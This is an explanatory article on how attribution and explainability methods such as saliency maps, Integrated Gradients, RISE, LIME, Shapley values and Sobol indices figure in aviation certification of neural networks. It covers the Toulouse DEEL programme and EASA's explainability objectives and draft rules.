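# Evaluating attribution and explainability methods for industrial certification

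## Why certification engineers asked for explanations

Explainability methods are meant to show a person why a neural network gave a particular output. A neural network is a long arithmetic expression whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. Nobody chooses the weights individually, and an engineer learns almost nothing from reading them, so the methods produce something easier to understand, such as a heatmap over an image or a short rule. Since 2018, researchers in Toulouse and aerospace and rail companies have together built such methods, along with tests of whether the explanations are true to the network. The companies wanted to use neural networks in products that an authority has to approve, and approval usually depends on knowing what each piece of the software is for.

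### How conventional software earns approval

Certification is an authority's finding, based on evidence from the applicant, that a product meets its safety requirements. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) describes it as the evaluation of an argument in which the applicant has to convince the authority that the system complies with the regulations. The accepted way to do so is to follow a mature standard. The regulations are short and abstract. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reduces the relevant European paragraphs to one requirement, that an avionic system do its intended job safely in all foreseeable conditions. The standards contain the working detail. For airborne software, the standard is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises as an acceptable means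 of compliance, that is, a method by which an applicant may show that a requirement is met.

The amount of work the standard requires depends on what happens if the function fails. Engineers grade each possible failure from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic" and give the function a matching assurance level, from E up to A. For the flight controls of a large transport aircraft, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) states that no single failure may cause the loss of the function, and that the loss may not occur more often than once in a billion hours. No test campaign could observe a rate that low in software, so the standards rely instead on the principle that stricter development rules should leave fewer faults.

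The central rule is traceability. Suppose a warning light must come on when two altitude readings differ by more than 200 feet. Engineers write code and a test for that requirement, and they record the links in both directions so that a reviewer can trace the requirement to the lines that implement it, or any line back to the requirement that justifies it.

Then the engineers run the tests and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests executed. In a report on the standard's previous edition, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, said this measurement shows how complete the requirements-based tests are and supports the claim that the software has no unintended function. Engineers must explain any code that never ran. NASA's handbook for its own software lists four possible explanations: the code does something essential that no requirement mentions, a requirement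 exists but its test is missing, the code serves no purpose, or the code belongs to a configuration that this system does not use. The project manager needs to act in each case.

### What learned weights do to the trace

ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from a Toulouse research institute, describes a camera-based runway detector for landing. The first stage finds the runway in the camera image and crops the picture around it, the second locates precise features of the runway in the crop, and the last computes the aircraft's position from those features.

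The difficulty starts with writing the requirement. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection, where no text or model can list all the ways a runway may look across weather, light and sensor quirks. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions of them, and assume that these will fill in what the written requirement leaves out. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification, and that it must be correct, complete and consistent, as a written requirement must. For example, the open dataset LARD holds over 17,000 synthetic images of runways and more than 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*. Its training images show 33 runways. A reviewer cannot check by reading whether 33 runways amount to a complete requirement for "runway".

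Engineers can trace the detector's code to requirements and test it as they always have. A routine that multiplies and adds, for example, traces to a requirement to multiply and add. But the detector's behaviour comes from its weights, and no weight traces to a functional requirement. Structural coverage also stops being informative, because the detector executes the same instructions for almost any image. A single photograph, with or without a runway in it, may bring code coverage to 100 percent.

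Suppose nearly all the training images show a taxiway parallel to the runway, and the network has come to rely on the taxiway. The taxiway would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. At an airfield without a taxiway, the detector might miss the runway. The coverage analysis is meant to expose unintended behaviour like this, which no requirement specifies and which could affect safety. But the code has no dead lines, and every test passes as long as the test images also show taxiways.

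Vidot and colleagues observe that conventional software never needed explanations, since requirements and traces together already account for every line of code. Once training breaks this traceability, they expect authorities to want explainability for added confidence, at least for functions with a high safety level. This assurance is looser than that of a trace, which covers all of the code, because a heatmap that exposes the taxiway does so only for the images somebody thought to look at.

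Aircraft already use some opaque components. Delseny and colleagues give the example of commercial processors, which are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Engineers trust these processors because they have been used widely for a long time, the rate of reported defects has fallen, and their instruction set is strictly defined. Delseny and colleagues doubt that this approach carries over to machine learning. It would be hard to apply to the runway detector, for example, because the detector would be new and built for one task, and its input could be anything the camera sees.

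### Kinds of explanation

An *attribution method* scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a sensor value) by its importance to one output of the model. For the runway detector, the output might be its confidence that a certain box in the image contains a runway, and the method would score every pixel.

A *saliency map* shows those scores as a heatmap over the picture. The engineer has reason to worry if the hot area lies on the taxiway. But even when it lies on the runway, the map doesn't show whether the network used the painted markings or only the contrast between asphalt and grass.

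A *concept* is a direction or component in the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) that people can recognise as something, such as "runway marking" or "wheel". Concept-based methods try to show what the network is responding to, which a saliency map does not.

A *local* explanation, such as a saliency map, explains one output for one input. A *global* explanation describes how the model generally behaves across its inputs, for example that the detector relies mainly on runway markings. The difference matters in certification because an authority approves the system's behaviour over its whole operational design domain, the stated conditions it was designed for.

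Most of these explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that engineers compute them for a model that is already trained and was not designed to be readable. Some models, such as decision trees, don't need post hoc explanations. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the path through those questions is the explanation. Delseny and colleagues note that this path could even serve as a set of detailed software requirements. However, decision trees do poorly on camera images.

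### The Toulouse programme

IRT Saint Exupéry is a technological research institute in Toulouse, where Airbus has a large part of its engineering. With partners in Québec, it runs DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project that began in France in September 2018. ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, became one of France's four interdisciplinary AI institutes in April 2019 and incorporated DEEL. The first phase had a budget of €30 million and, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL, le programme en intelligence artificielle robuste et explicable*, 27 partners, 15 of them industrial. A second four-year phase began in January 2024. Researchers and company engineers work in the same place, and the project publishes its tools openly, including the explainability toolkit Xplique. The industrial partners in Québec are Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell. *DEEL*,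 from Laval University's data institute IID, announces a new phase in Québec for 2026 to 2031.

Confiance.ai was a larger national programme with overlapping members. Thirteen companies and research bodies, including Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault and IRT Saint Exupéry, founded it in January 2021. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) describes its aim as a shared method and set of tools for putting trustworthy AI into critical products, with explainability as one of nine groups of components. The programme has since ended, and according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, a European association now maintains its results.

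The most important document here is the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, already mentioned, which DEEL's certification workgroup published in March 2021. The workgroup first met in April 2019, and its members came from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental, the French railway company SNCF, the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the defence procurement agency, among others. Pagetti counts 48 sessions in which certification people and AI people taught each other their subjects. An EASA specialist was among the white paper's reviewers, although the text does not commit the reviewers or their employers. The paper covers only models whose training ends before the system enters service, and it lists explainability as the fifth of seven main challenges for certifying them.

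### What the white paper asked of an explanation

The explainability chapter defines understanding a system as being able to infer how it will behave without running experiments on it. By this demanding standard, a good explanation of the runway detector would let an engineer predict how the detector will behave at an airfield that is new to it.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish two qualities an explanation can lack. *Interpretability* is the capacity of a representation to connect with a person's mental model. A series of pictures of a falling ball is interpretable because anyone can match it to the familiar path of a falling object. *Completeness* is the capacity to describe the phenomenon well enough for a given goal. Its two parts are precision (how much detail the person needs) and scope (the conditions under which the explanation holds). An explanation that omits general relativity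 can still be complete if the goal is to predict the ball's path. A saliency map is interpretable but rather incomplete. Anyone can see the hot spot, but the map gives little detail about how the pixels mattered, and its scope is one image.

The right balance depends on who is asking. The chapter distinguishes three audiences:

- Regular users need highly interpretable information and few details of the processing.
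- Model developers, together with the experts in the application, need precision about how inputs relate to outputs, so completeness comes first.
- External entities, chiefly the regulatory agencies, have to judge whether the model has the properties required of it. They may also ask for proof that the regular users get usable explanations.

Vidot and colleagues divide the aviation audience a little differently, into designer, authority, pilot and accident investigator.

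The chapter describes two purposes for explanations in certification, one of which is to give the authority confidence. If an applicant could explain the model's behaviour precisely and show correctly how it relates to the task, the authority could understand the design it was assessing. Delseny and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee such explanations, and that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct "are still lacking". They suggest that one might rebuild a causal model of what the network does, or attach a confidence metric to each explanation. However, they note that a causal model complete enough to explain the network could probably replace it.

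The concession considerably weakens the first purpose, because an authority that gains confidence from a wrong explanation is worse off than one that knows it has no explanation. The subgroup that wrote the white paper's chapter on verification was less concerned about this. It proposed using explainability techniques during validation to check what information a model bases its decisions on, but the check is only as reliable as the technique.

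The other purpose is to help the person operating the system, whose needs depend on how autonomous the system is. With a fully autonomous system, explanations matter mostly after an accident, when investigators look for the root cause and have the harder job of determining which other situations would trigger the same fault. Where the system can hand control back to a human, the operator has very little time to understand what is going on, why the handover happened and what to do. Explaining the model's internal logic at that moment is unnecessary and may even be counterproductive. Where a human supervises every decision, the chapter does call for explanations. A doctor reviewing a proposed diagnosis has to know why the model preferred it to the alternatives. A driver needs to see immediately which element of the surroundings led to the decision, and the causes behind it matter less. Of all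 these needs, the driver's is closest to what a saliency map provides.

In the chapter on resilience, Delseny and colleagues mention that a system could monitor its own explanations in operation and treat any decision without one as suspect, but they add that "in practice, this approach seems hard to apply". They don't say why, but there is a clear reason at least for attribution methods. Such a method returns a heatmap for every image, sensible or not, so no decision would ever be flagged for lacking an explanation. Someone would have to define correctly what a *bad* heatmap looks like.

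The workgroup thought a model could remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification required explainability. If a formal proof fully covers the top-level requirements, the applicant may also be able to skip some of the intermediate steps. In 2021, however, such proofs mostly worked only for small networks, so they did not help with a camera-based detector.

The chapter closes with five open questions:

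- How can engineers make sure that operators can relate the information they receive to their own knowledge of the domain?
- How can a system give operators what is necessary and sufficient for the action they must take, in the time they have?
- To what extent does certification need explainability?
- When is an explanation acceptable, and what metrics would measure the confidence it deserves?
- How should investigators find out and explain what happened after an incident or accident?

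It was up to the authorities to decide how much explainability was needed. The metrics were a research problem, and Pagetti lists explainability among the topics the workgroup handed to DEEL's researchers.

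## What aviation rules ask of an explanation

The DEEL white paper left the authorities to decide how much explainability certification needs. The latest finished statement of the European position is Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It consists mainly of numbered objectives, each a sentence on what "the applicant should" do. For many of them, EASA adds an early, "anticipated" means of compliance. Nineteen objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, concern explainability.

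EASA may cite the Concept Paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the rules apply to one project. The paper can therefore matter a great deal to a company, although it isn't law and EASA doesn't present it as definitive guidance. EASA expects to handle the first AI systems through Certification Review Items and Special Conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

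EASA currently accepts neural networks trained on labelled examples only if no item in the machine-learning part of the system has assurance level A or B, the two strictest. It would therefore not accept a runway detector whose failure could be catastrophic, however well its makers could explain it.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Of these terms, "reliable" comes closest to fidelity, the match between an explanation and what the model computes. EASA divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operation explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work,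 such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

### Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators

Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations during the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant should describe what each of them needs. EASA wants the explanations to support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of bias that remains in the trained model, and the absence of unintended behaviour.

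For the runway detector that has come to rely on taxiways, a heatmap highlighting the taxiway would show engineers something about how input relates to output and would expose the bias. The claim that the detector has no unintended behaviour is much broader, because it covers every image the detector could receive in its operational design domain. EASA does not specify how much of the evidence for that claim should come from explanations and how much from tests and data.

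EASA makes explanations depend on *learning assurance*, its term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model's data, training and verification. It calls explainability "impractical" without that confidence. An applicant therefore can't offer a persuasive heatmap in place of representative data or good test results. In turn, EASA expects explainability methods to support the learning assurance objectives, and it acknowledges that learning assurance alone may leave the inside of a neural network too opaque. Under one of these objectives, LM-02, the applicant must include the "explainability capabilities" of the chosen model in the written requirements for training.

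EXP-03 is the objective that concerns explanation methods directly. The applicant should identify and document methods that meet the needs listed under EXP-02, either for the model as a whole or for single outputs. For examples, EASA refers to CoDANN II, a 2021 report from its partnership with Daedalean, a company that also worked with it on a visual landing guidance system. The examples apply to convolutional neural networks, the type that engineers commonly use for images:

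- For the model as a whole, they are visualisations of filters (the small patterns the network looks for), generative methods, and the inputs that activate a part of the network most strongly.
- For single outputs, they are local approximation (a simple model fitted around one input), visualisations of the network's activations, and saliency maps.

EXP-03 is the only one of the nineteen objectives that mentions saliency maps. EASA describes the material as "illustrative at this point in time" and expects research and standardisation to produce better techniques, so citing EXP-03 as an endorsement of saliency maps would read too much into it. The objective is also easy to satisfy. It requires an applicant to name and document a method, but not to test whether the method's explanations match the network.

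Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 cover confidence and monitoring, which most explainability researchers would treat as a separate subject. The system should indicate a confidence level for its output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. It should also check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, its outputs within the specified performance limits, and its confidence within the specified level. The results of these checks go into the recorded data.

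Such monitoring could warn the crew that the fog is thicker than in any training image, but it would not explain why the detector placed the runway where it did. It might also miss the taxiway problem. If taxiways were not a parameter of the operational design domain, an airfield without one would pass the input check, and the network could report a wrong position there with high confidence. Engineers can check a confidence figure directly, by counting how often the detector is right when it reports 90 percent, but there is no equally simple count for a heatmap.

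EXP-09 is about recording. The applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve whatever data people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA has three uses in mind:

- The airline or other operator monitors the safety of its own operations.
- The applicant looks for deviations in service, such as inputs drifting away from what the design assumed.
- Accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before a crash, for which an airborne system needs a crashworthy memory on board.

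The recording provisions do not specifically call for heatmaps. This is sensible for post hoc explanations, because an investigator with the recorded images and an exact copy of the network could compute an attribution months later, perhaps with a better method than any available when the aircraft entered service.

The Concept Paper also requires applicants who reuse an approved model to revisit its explanation methods under EXP-03 if the model moves to another installation, serves another application or comes from a changed development environment. If only the computer that runs the model changes, EASA expects no change to the methods.

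### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Whether a pilot or controller needs an explanation depends on how large a part the system plays in the decision. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by their authority, but a higher level does not always mean that the end user has a greater need for explanation.

| Level | Example | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Improved display of nearby traffic in the cockpit | Nothing beyond what existing systems provide |
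| 1B, assistance | An assistant that proposes the best diversion | Explanations that support the user's own decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Explanations that help the user work with the system, at a bearable mental cost |
| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot in single-pilot operations | Explanations good enough to negotiate over a common goal |
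| 3A, automation with a human safeguard | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough information to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B, full automation | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

The Level 3 rows are only an outlook, since Issue 2 sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. A runway detector that only draws a box on the pilot's display would probably count as Level 1A. EASA considers its existing flight-deck design rules sufficient there, so it would not expect a heatmap in the cockpit. But it anticipates needing explanations for engineers at every level, and at Level 3B these would be the only explanations needed. The effort they require depends mainly on how serious a failure would be.

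For the levels where end users need explanations, EXP-10 has the applicant describe that need for each relevant output. EASA proposes five attributes for assessing an explanation in practice: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

Understandability (EXP-11) means that the explanation is clear, unambiguous and in a form that suits the user's task. Relevance (EXP-12) means that the user can judge from the explanation whether the decision was appropriate. EASA suggests that such an explanation might include the goal of the action, the context the system took into account, the source of the data and the weight of each factor in the decision. Attribution methods return something close to those weights. But the useful factors for a pilot considering a diversion would be things like weather and fuel, which a method that scores individual pixels cannot supply.

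The level of abstraction (EXP-13), meaning the amount of detail in an explanation, should depend on the user's expertise, the time available and the user's trust in the system. Under EXP-14, users can adjust it where the system allows. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation. This is reasonable when that trust is justified, but a pilot whose trust is misplaced needs the detail most.

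Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the explanation arrives and whether the user can ask for more. Some of the explanation comes before the flight, because a pilot who learned in training how the system works can often interpret its actions unaided. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the flight, information should come before any action that affects the conduct of the operation. For example, if the system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, which agrees with the white paper's conclusion about handovers.

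Two further objectives link these explanations to the monitoring described earlier. Users should have procedures for handling the monitors' outputs (EXP-18) and should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act on it (EXP-19).

### Validity, and the missing threshold

Validity is the most important attribute of an explanation for certification, and EXP-17 is the only objective about it. The applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the task. EASA provides no anticipated means of compliance for this sentence and does not say there what would make an explanation valid.

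A "valid" explanation under EXP-17 could mean at least two things, either that it is faithful to the model or that an expert would find it reasonable. The taxiway case shows how these readings can conflict. Suppose the detector relies on the taxiway, but a heatmap highlights the runway markings. The pilot, who can see the markings, would accept them as a proper reason to believe there is a runway, so the heatmap would pass under the second reading even though it misrepresents the network. A heatmap highlighting the taxiway would pass only under the first, because it is faithful to the network but shows a poor reason for the detection. Under the second reading, an applicant could therefore satisfy EXP-17 with explanations that hide the fault. The word "reliable" in EASA's definition of explainability favours the first reading but doesn't rule out the second.

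None of the nineteen objectives sets a fidelity threshold, which is not unusual, because EASA often leaves the number to the applicant. Under LM-02, for example, the applicant has to choose metrics for the model's robustness and stability and state acceptable levels for them, and under LM-04 the applicant has to provide quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises to new data. A reviewer can then check whether the chosen level is strict enough and whether the model reaches it. For explanations, however, EASA doesn't require the applicant to name a metric.

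The gap is wider because EXP-17 is one of the operational objectives, which protect pilots and controllers. The development objectives have no equivalent, even though engineers and authorities are the ones who would use an explanation as evidence that a model has no unintended behaviour. EASA allows the methods chosen under EXP-03 to be used for end users too, so a method might not be subject to a validity requirement until its heatmaps are shown in the cockpit.

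The Concept Paper's treatment of surrogate models could serve as a template for a stricter rule. A surrogate model is an approximation of a more detailed model, such as a physics simulation of an aircraft, that takes less computation to run. Under SU-01, the applicant should record the accuracy and fidelity of the detailed model so that engineers can verify the surrogate against it. EASA adds that the surrogate should be as accurate as the detailed model is credible, or that the applicant should compensate for the difference. A similar requirement could apply to explanations, since an explanation is also a simplified stand-in for a complicated model. But the comparison is harder to make for an explanation. A surrogate and a simulation both predict the same quantity, such as the load on a wing, so engineers can calculate the difference between their predictions. A heatmap is not the same kind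 of output as a runway detector's, so somebody first has to decide what to compare.

EASA has a fair reason for leaving this open: it calls explainability a key area of current research and expects to add objectives or means of compliance as best practices emerge. A threshold in 2024 would have committed aviation to a metric early. It's less clear where the missing measure will come from. EASA planned to complete its means of compliance partly from a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), but a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists MLEAP's topics as generalisation, data and robustness, which leaves out explainability.

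### From guidance to rules

The binding law is so far quite general. EASA considers its existing requirements for system safety and flight-deck design still valid for AI systems, provided that new standards and means of compliance fill the gaps. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the law that governs EASA's work. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed changes to both laws to make the AI rules simpler to implement.

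EASA started rulemaking task RMT.0742 to turn its own guidance into rules. The first step creates a general framework for trustworthy AI, and the second adapts it to the separate domains of aviation. The first step produced Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA issued for comment. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published the notice on 10 November 2025, and it covers detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2).

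The proposal therefore differs from the Concept Paper mainly in status. If EASA adopts it, aviation will have formal specifications for AI trustworthiness, whereas applicants have so far had only a preview of what the agency might expect. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article from a training-industry publisher, lists explainability among the framework's elements, along with technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight.

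The Concept Paper includes an ethics objective for the applicant to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI system. In EASA's slides on the proposal, "interaction with AI" moves from ethics to explainability, and over-reliance moves to human factors. Explainability would then include a plain disclosure, which an applicant can provide without knowing anything about how the network reached its output.

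The consultation lasted three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and closed in February 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* names the FAA, Amazon, Boeing, Thales and CAE among the members of the rulemaking group that helped write the draft. Thales and CAE are also DEEL partners.

EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Under EASA's terms of reference, those links could extend to aircrew licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and all related certification specifications. In September 2026 EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, and its list of recent work included neither a final decision nor the second NPA.

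On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, including operations with no human end user present, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward (EASA, 2026). The questions that EASA recommended to other authorities in September 2026 give some idea of its priorities. They include explanations under the human role, together with alerts, override and training. The questions about AI assurance cover data, performance, generalisation and robustness, but not explanations.

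A measure of validity could also come from industry. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been preparing a standard for aviation AI, ARP6983/ED-324, which EASA described in March 2024 as still under way. EASA's general means of compliance are meant to refer to applicable industry standards and add to them where necessary, so a test of explanations in such a standard could gain official standing, much as DO-178C did for conventional software. EASA also follows the international AI standards committee ISO/IEC SC 42, whose work includes ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification on explainability for AI systems in general. Because this specification is not an aviation rule, an applicant would still have to persuade EASA that it suited an aircraft.

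Applicants can also compensate for weak explanations with an additional layer of protection. Under objective SRM-01, they should decide whether learning assurance and explainability together are enough, or whether the system needs this extra layer to address the remaining risk. EASA includes this option because it accepts that engineers may not always be able to explain a model's inner workings. For the runway detector, the extra layer might be an independent check of the computed position against satellite navigation. The applicant could then use that check to support its case, and EASA could assess it by familiar methods.

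## How attribution methods work, and what Xplique provides

Attribution methods score input features by their importance to one output. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) says the central problem is how to define importance. Each family of methods defines it differently, so an applicant who names a method under EASA's objective EXP-03 also chooses a definition, perhaps without noticing.

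A small model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, shows how the methods differ. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Some methods need a baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature, which here is 0. x₁ could represent the runway's painted markings and x₂ its edges, with the model as a detector that responds only when both are visible.

### Methods that use gradients

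The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope with respect to a feature measures how much the output would change if the feature changed by a tiny amount. In the product, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 here, and the slope with respect to x₂ is also 1. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the slope for every pixel.

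Heatmaps of raw gradients tend to look like noise. They can also miss features that the model relied on. When a detector's score for a runway is close to its maximum, the score can hardly rise further, so the gradient may be close to zero even on the markings that produced the high score.

*SmoothGrad* reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image, each with a little random noise δ added:

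score of xᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points x + δ

About 80 copies are typical. The score then describes the slope around the image as well as at the image itself. For the product, the score is still 1 because the noise averages out. A variant called VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. For the product, it would return the variance of the added noise, which the user chose.

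*Integrated Gradients* compares the input with a baseline b:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from the baseline to the real picture. The method averages each feature's gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the slope for x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its average is 1/2 and each input scores 1/2. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For any smooth model, the scores add up to this difference, so Integrated Gradients divides a change in output among the features, whereas the plain gradient measures a rate. Because of the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ), a pixel that already has the baseline's value scores exactly zero, however the network uses it. With the usual black baseline, very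 dark asphalt would score close to zero.

*Grad-CAM* works only on convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM takes the maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer and gives each map a weight wᵏ, the average gradient of the output with respect to that map's cells:

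heatmap = max(0, Σ wᵏAᵏ)

The result shows where the evidence for the output lies on the network's coarse grid. It omits evidence against the output, because the formula sets negative values to zero. In ResNet50, a common image network, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and a distant runway might fit into a single cell. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which makes the heatmap look smooth and more precise than it is.

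### Methods that hide parts of the input

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. A company that buys a detector from a supplier may only be able to send it images and read the scores. It then needs a *black-box* method, which uses only inputs and outputs. These methods hide parts of the input and measure how the scores change.

*Occlusion* hides one region at a time:

score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = bᵢ)

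Hiding either input of the product takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1. The scores add up to 2 even though the output is 1, because occlusion tests each input separately, without requiring the scores to sum to the output. Occlusion also has trouble with redundant features. If a detector can work from either the markings or the edges alone, hiding one changes nothing, so both score 0.

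*RISE* hides many regions at once. It draws random masks m, usually on a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell stays visible with probability 1/2, and enlarges them to cover the image. The score of a region is the average output over the masks that left it visible:

score of xᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel. When x₁ is visible, x₂ is also visible half the time, and the product is 1 only then, so x₁ scores 1/2. If the model had a third input and ignored it, RISE would still give that input a score of 1/4, the average output over all masks, instead of 0. Only the contrast within a RISE map is therefore informative. According to Fel, one explanation takes about 8,000 model calls.

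*LIME* groups neighbouring pixels into patches, hides random sets of patches, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. If u is a list of 1s and 0s recording which patches are visible, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

E[π(u) × (f(x masked by u) − w·u)²] + Ω(w)

Here π sets how much each mask counts, and Ω penalises complicated fits. LIME finds the weighted sum of patches that best approximates the model near this image, and each patch's weight is its score. A weighted sum cannot reproduce a product, so the result for the example is an approximation. If all masks count equally and there is no penalty, each input scores 1/2 when the linear model includes a constant term and 1/3 when it does not.

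*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team fairly among its players. Write f(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are visible, and d for the number of features:

score of xᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Equivalently, one can reveal the features one by one in random order, note how much the output rises when xᵢ appears, and average over all orders. In the product, the input that appears first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets 1/2 on average. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set, and 49 patches have more than 500 trillion possible sets. Tools such as Kernel SHAP therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets.

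### The Sobol method

Sobol indices, introduced in the 1990s, are a standard way for engineers who simulate physical systems to find out which uncertain input causes most of the variation in a result. Some safety engineers will already know the mathematics from other jobs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied the indices to image regions, as part of DEEL.

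The method starts with random masks. It divides the image into d regions, by default 11 × 11 = 121, and gives each region an independent random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1. A region with Mᵢ = 1 stays as it is, a region with Mᵢ = 0 takes the baseline value μ, and anything in between fades it part of the way:

masked image = x ⊙ M + (1 − M)μ

With partial masks, which fade regions of an image by degrees, engineers can measure the model's response more finely than with RISE and LIME, which switch regions fully on or off. They can also blur the regions instead.

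Because the masks are random, the model's output varies, with some variance V. The regions vary independently of one another, which means that V splits in exactly one way into separate contributions:

V = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

Vᵢ is the part due to region i alone. To find it, one fixes Mᵢ, averages the output over all the other masks, and measures how much that average changes as Mᵢ changes. Vᵢⱼ is what regions i and j contribute together beyond their separate effects, and so on up to all d regions at once. Two indices follow for each region:

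- The *first-order index* Sᵢ = Vᵢ/V is the share of the variance that region i causes by itself.
- The *total index* Tᵢ adds up every contribution in which region i takes part, alone or with others, and divides by V.

A total index near zero means the region hardly matters. A large gap between Tᵢ and Sᵢ means the region's effect depends on what else is visible. Fel and colleagues give the example of a lynx, where the tips of the ears affect the network's prediction only if an eye is visible.

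In the product example, suppose each mask is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The output M₁M₂ is then 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average output is 0 when M₁ is 0 and 1/2 when M₁ is 1. These two averages have a variance of 1/16, so the first-order index of x₁ is 1/16 ÷ 3/16 = 1/3, and x₂ has the same index by symmetry. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs. It counts towards the total index of both, so each total is 2/3.

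These values depend on the masks as well as the model. If M₁ and M₂ take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, as in the published method, the first-order index becomes 3/7 and the total index 4/7, so the interaction looks smaller for the same model.

A real network has far too many contributions to list (2¹²¹ of them on the default grid), so the method estimates the indices from samples. It draws two tables of masks, A and B, with N rows each. For every region i it builds another table, C⁽ⁱ⁾, which is a copy of A except that the column for region i comes from B. Then it runs the model on every masked image and computes

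Tᵢ ≈ [1/(2N)] Σ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / V

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − [1/(2N)] Σ (f(Bⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / V

Rows of A and C⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in region i, so a large difference between their outputs means region i matters given whatever else is visible. Rows of B and C⁽ⁱ⁾ share only region i, so if their outputs are close, region i largely determines the result by itself. In the product, f(A) and f(C⁽¹⁾) differ only when x₂ is visible and the two draws of M₁ disagree, which happens a quarter of the time. Half of 1/4, divided by 3/16, gives 2/3 again.

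The procedure needs N(d + 2) model calls. With N = 32 and d = 121 regions, that is 3,936 calls, about half as many as RISE uses. Fel and colleagues draw the masks from a sequence designed to cover the range of possible masks more evenly than random numbers do, so the estimate converges sooner. The sequence is also deterministic, which should help reviewers recompute a heatmap.

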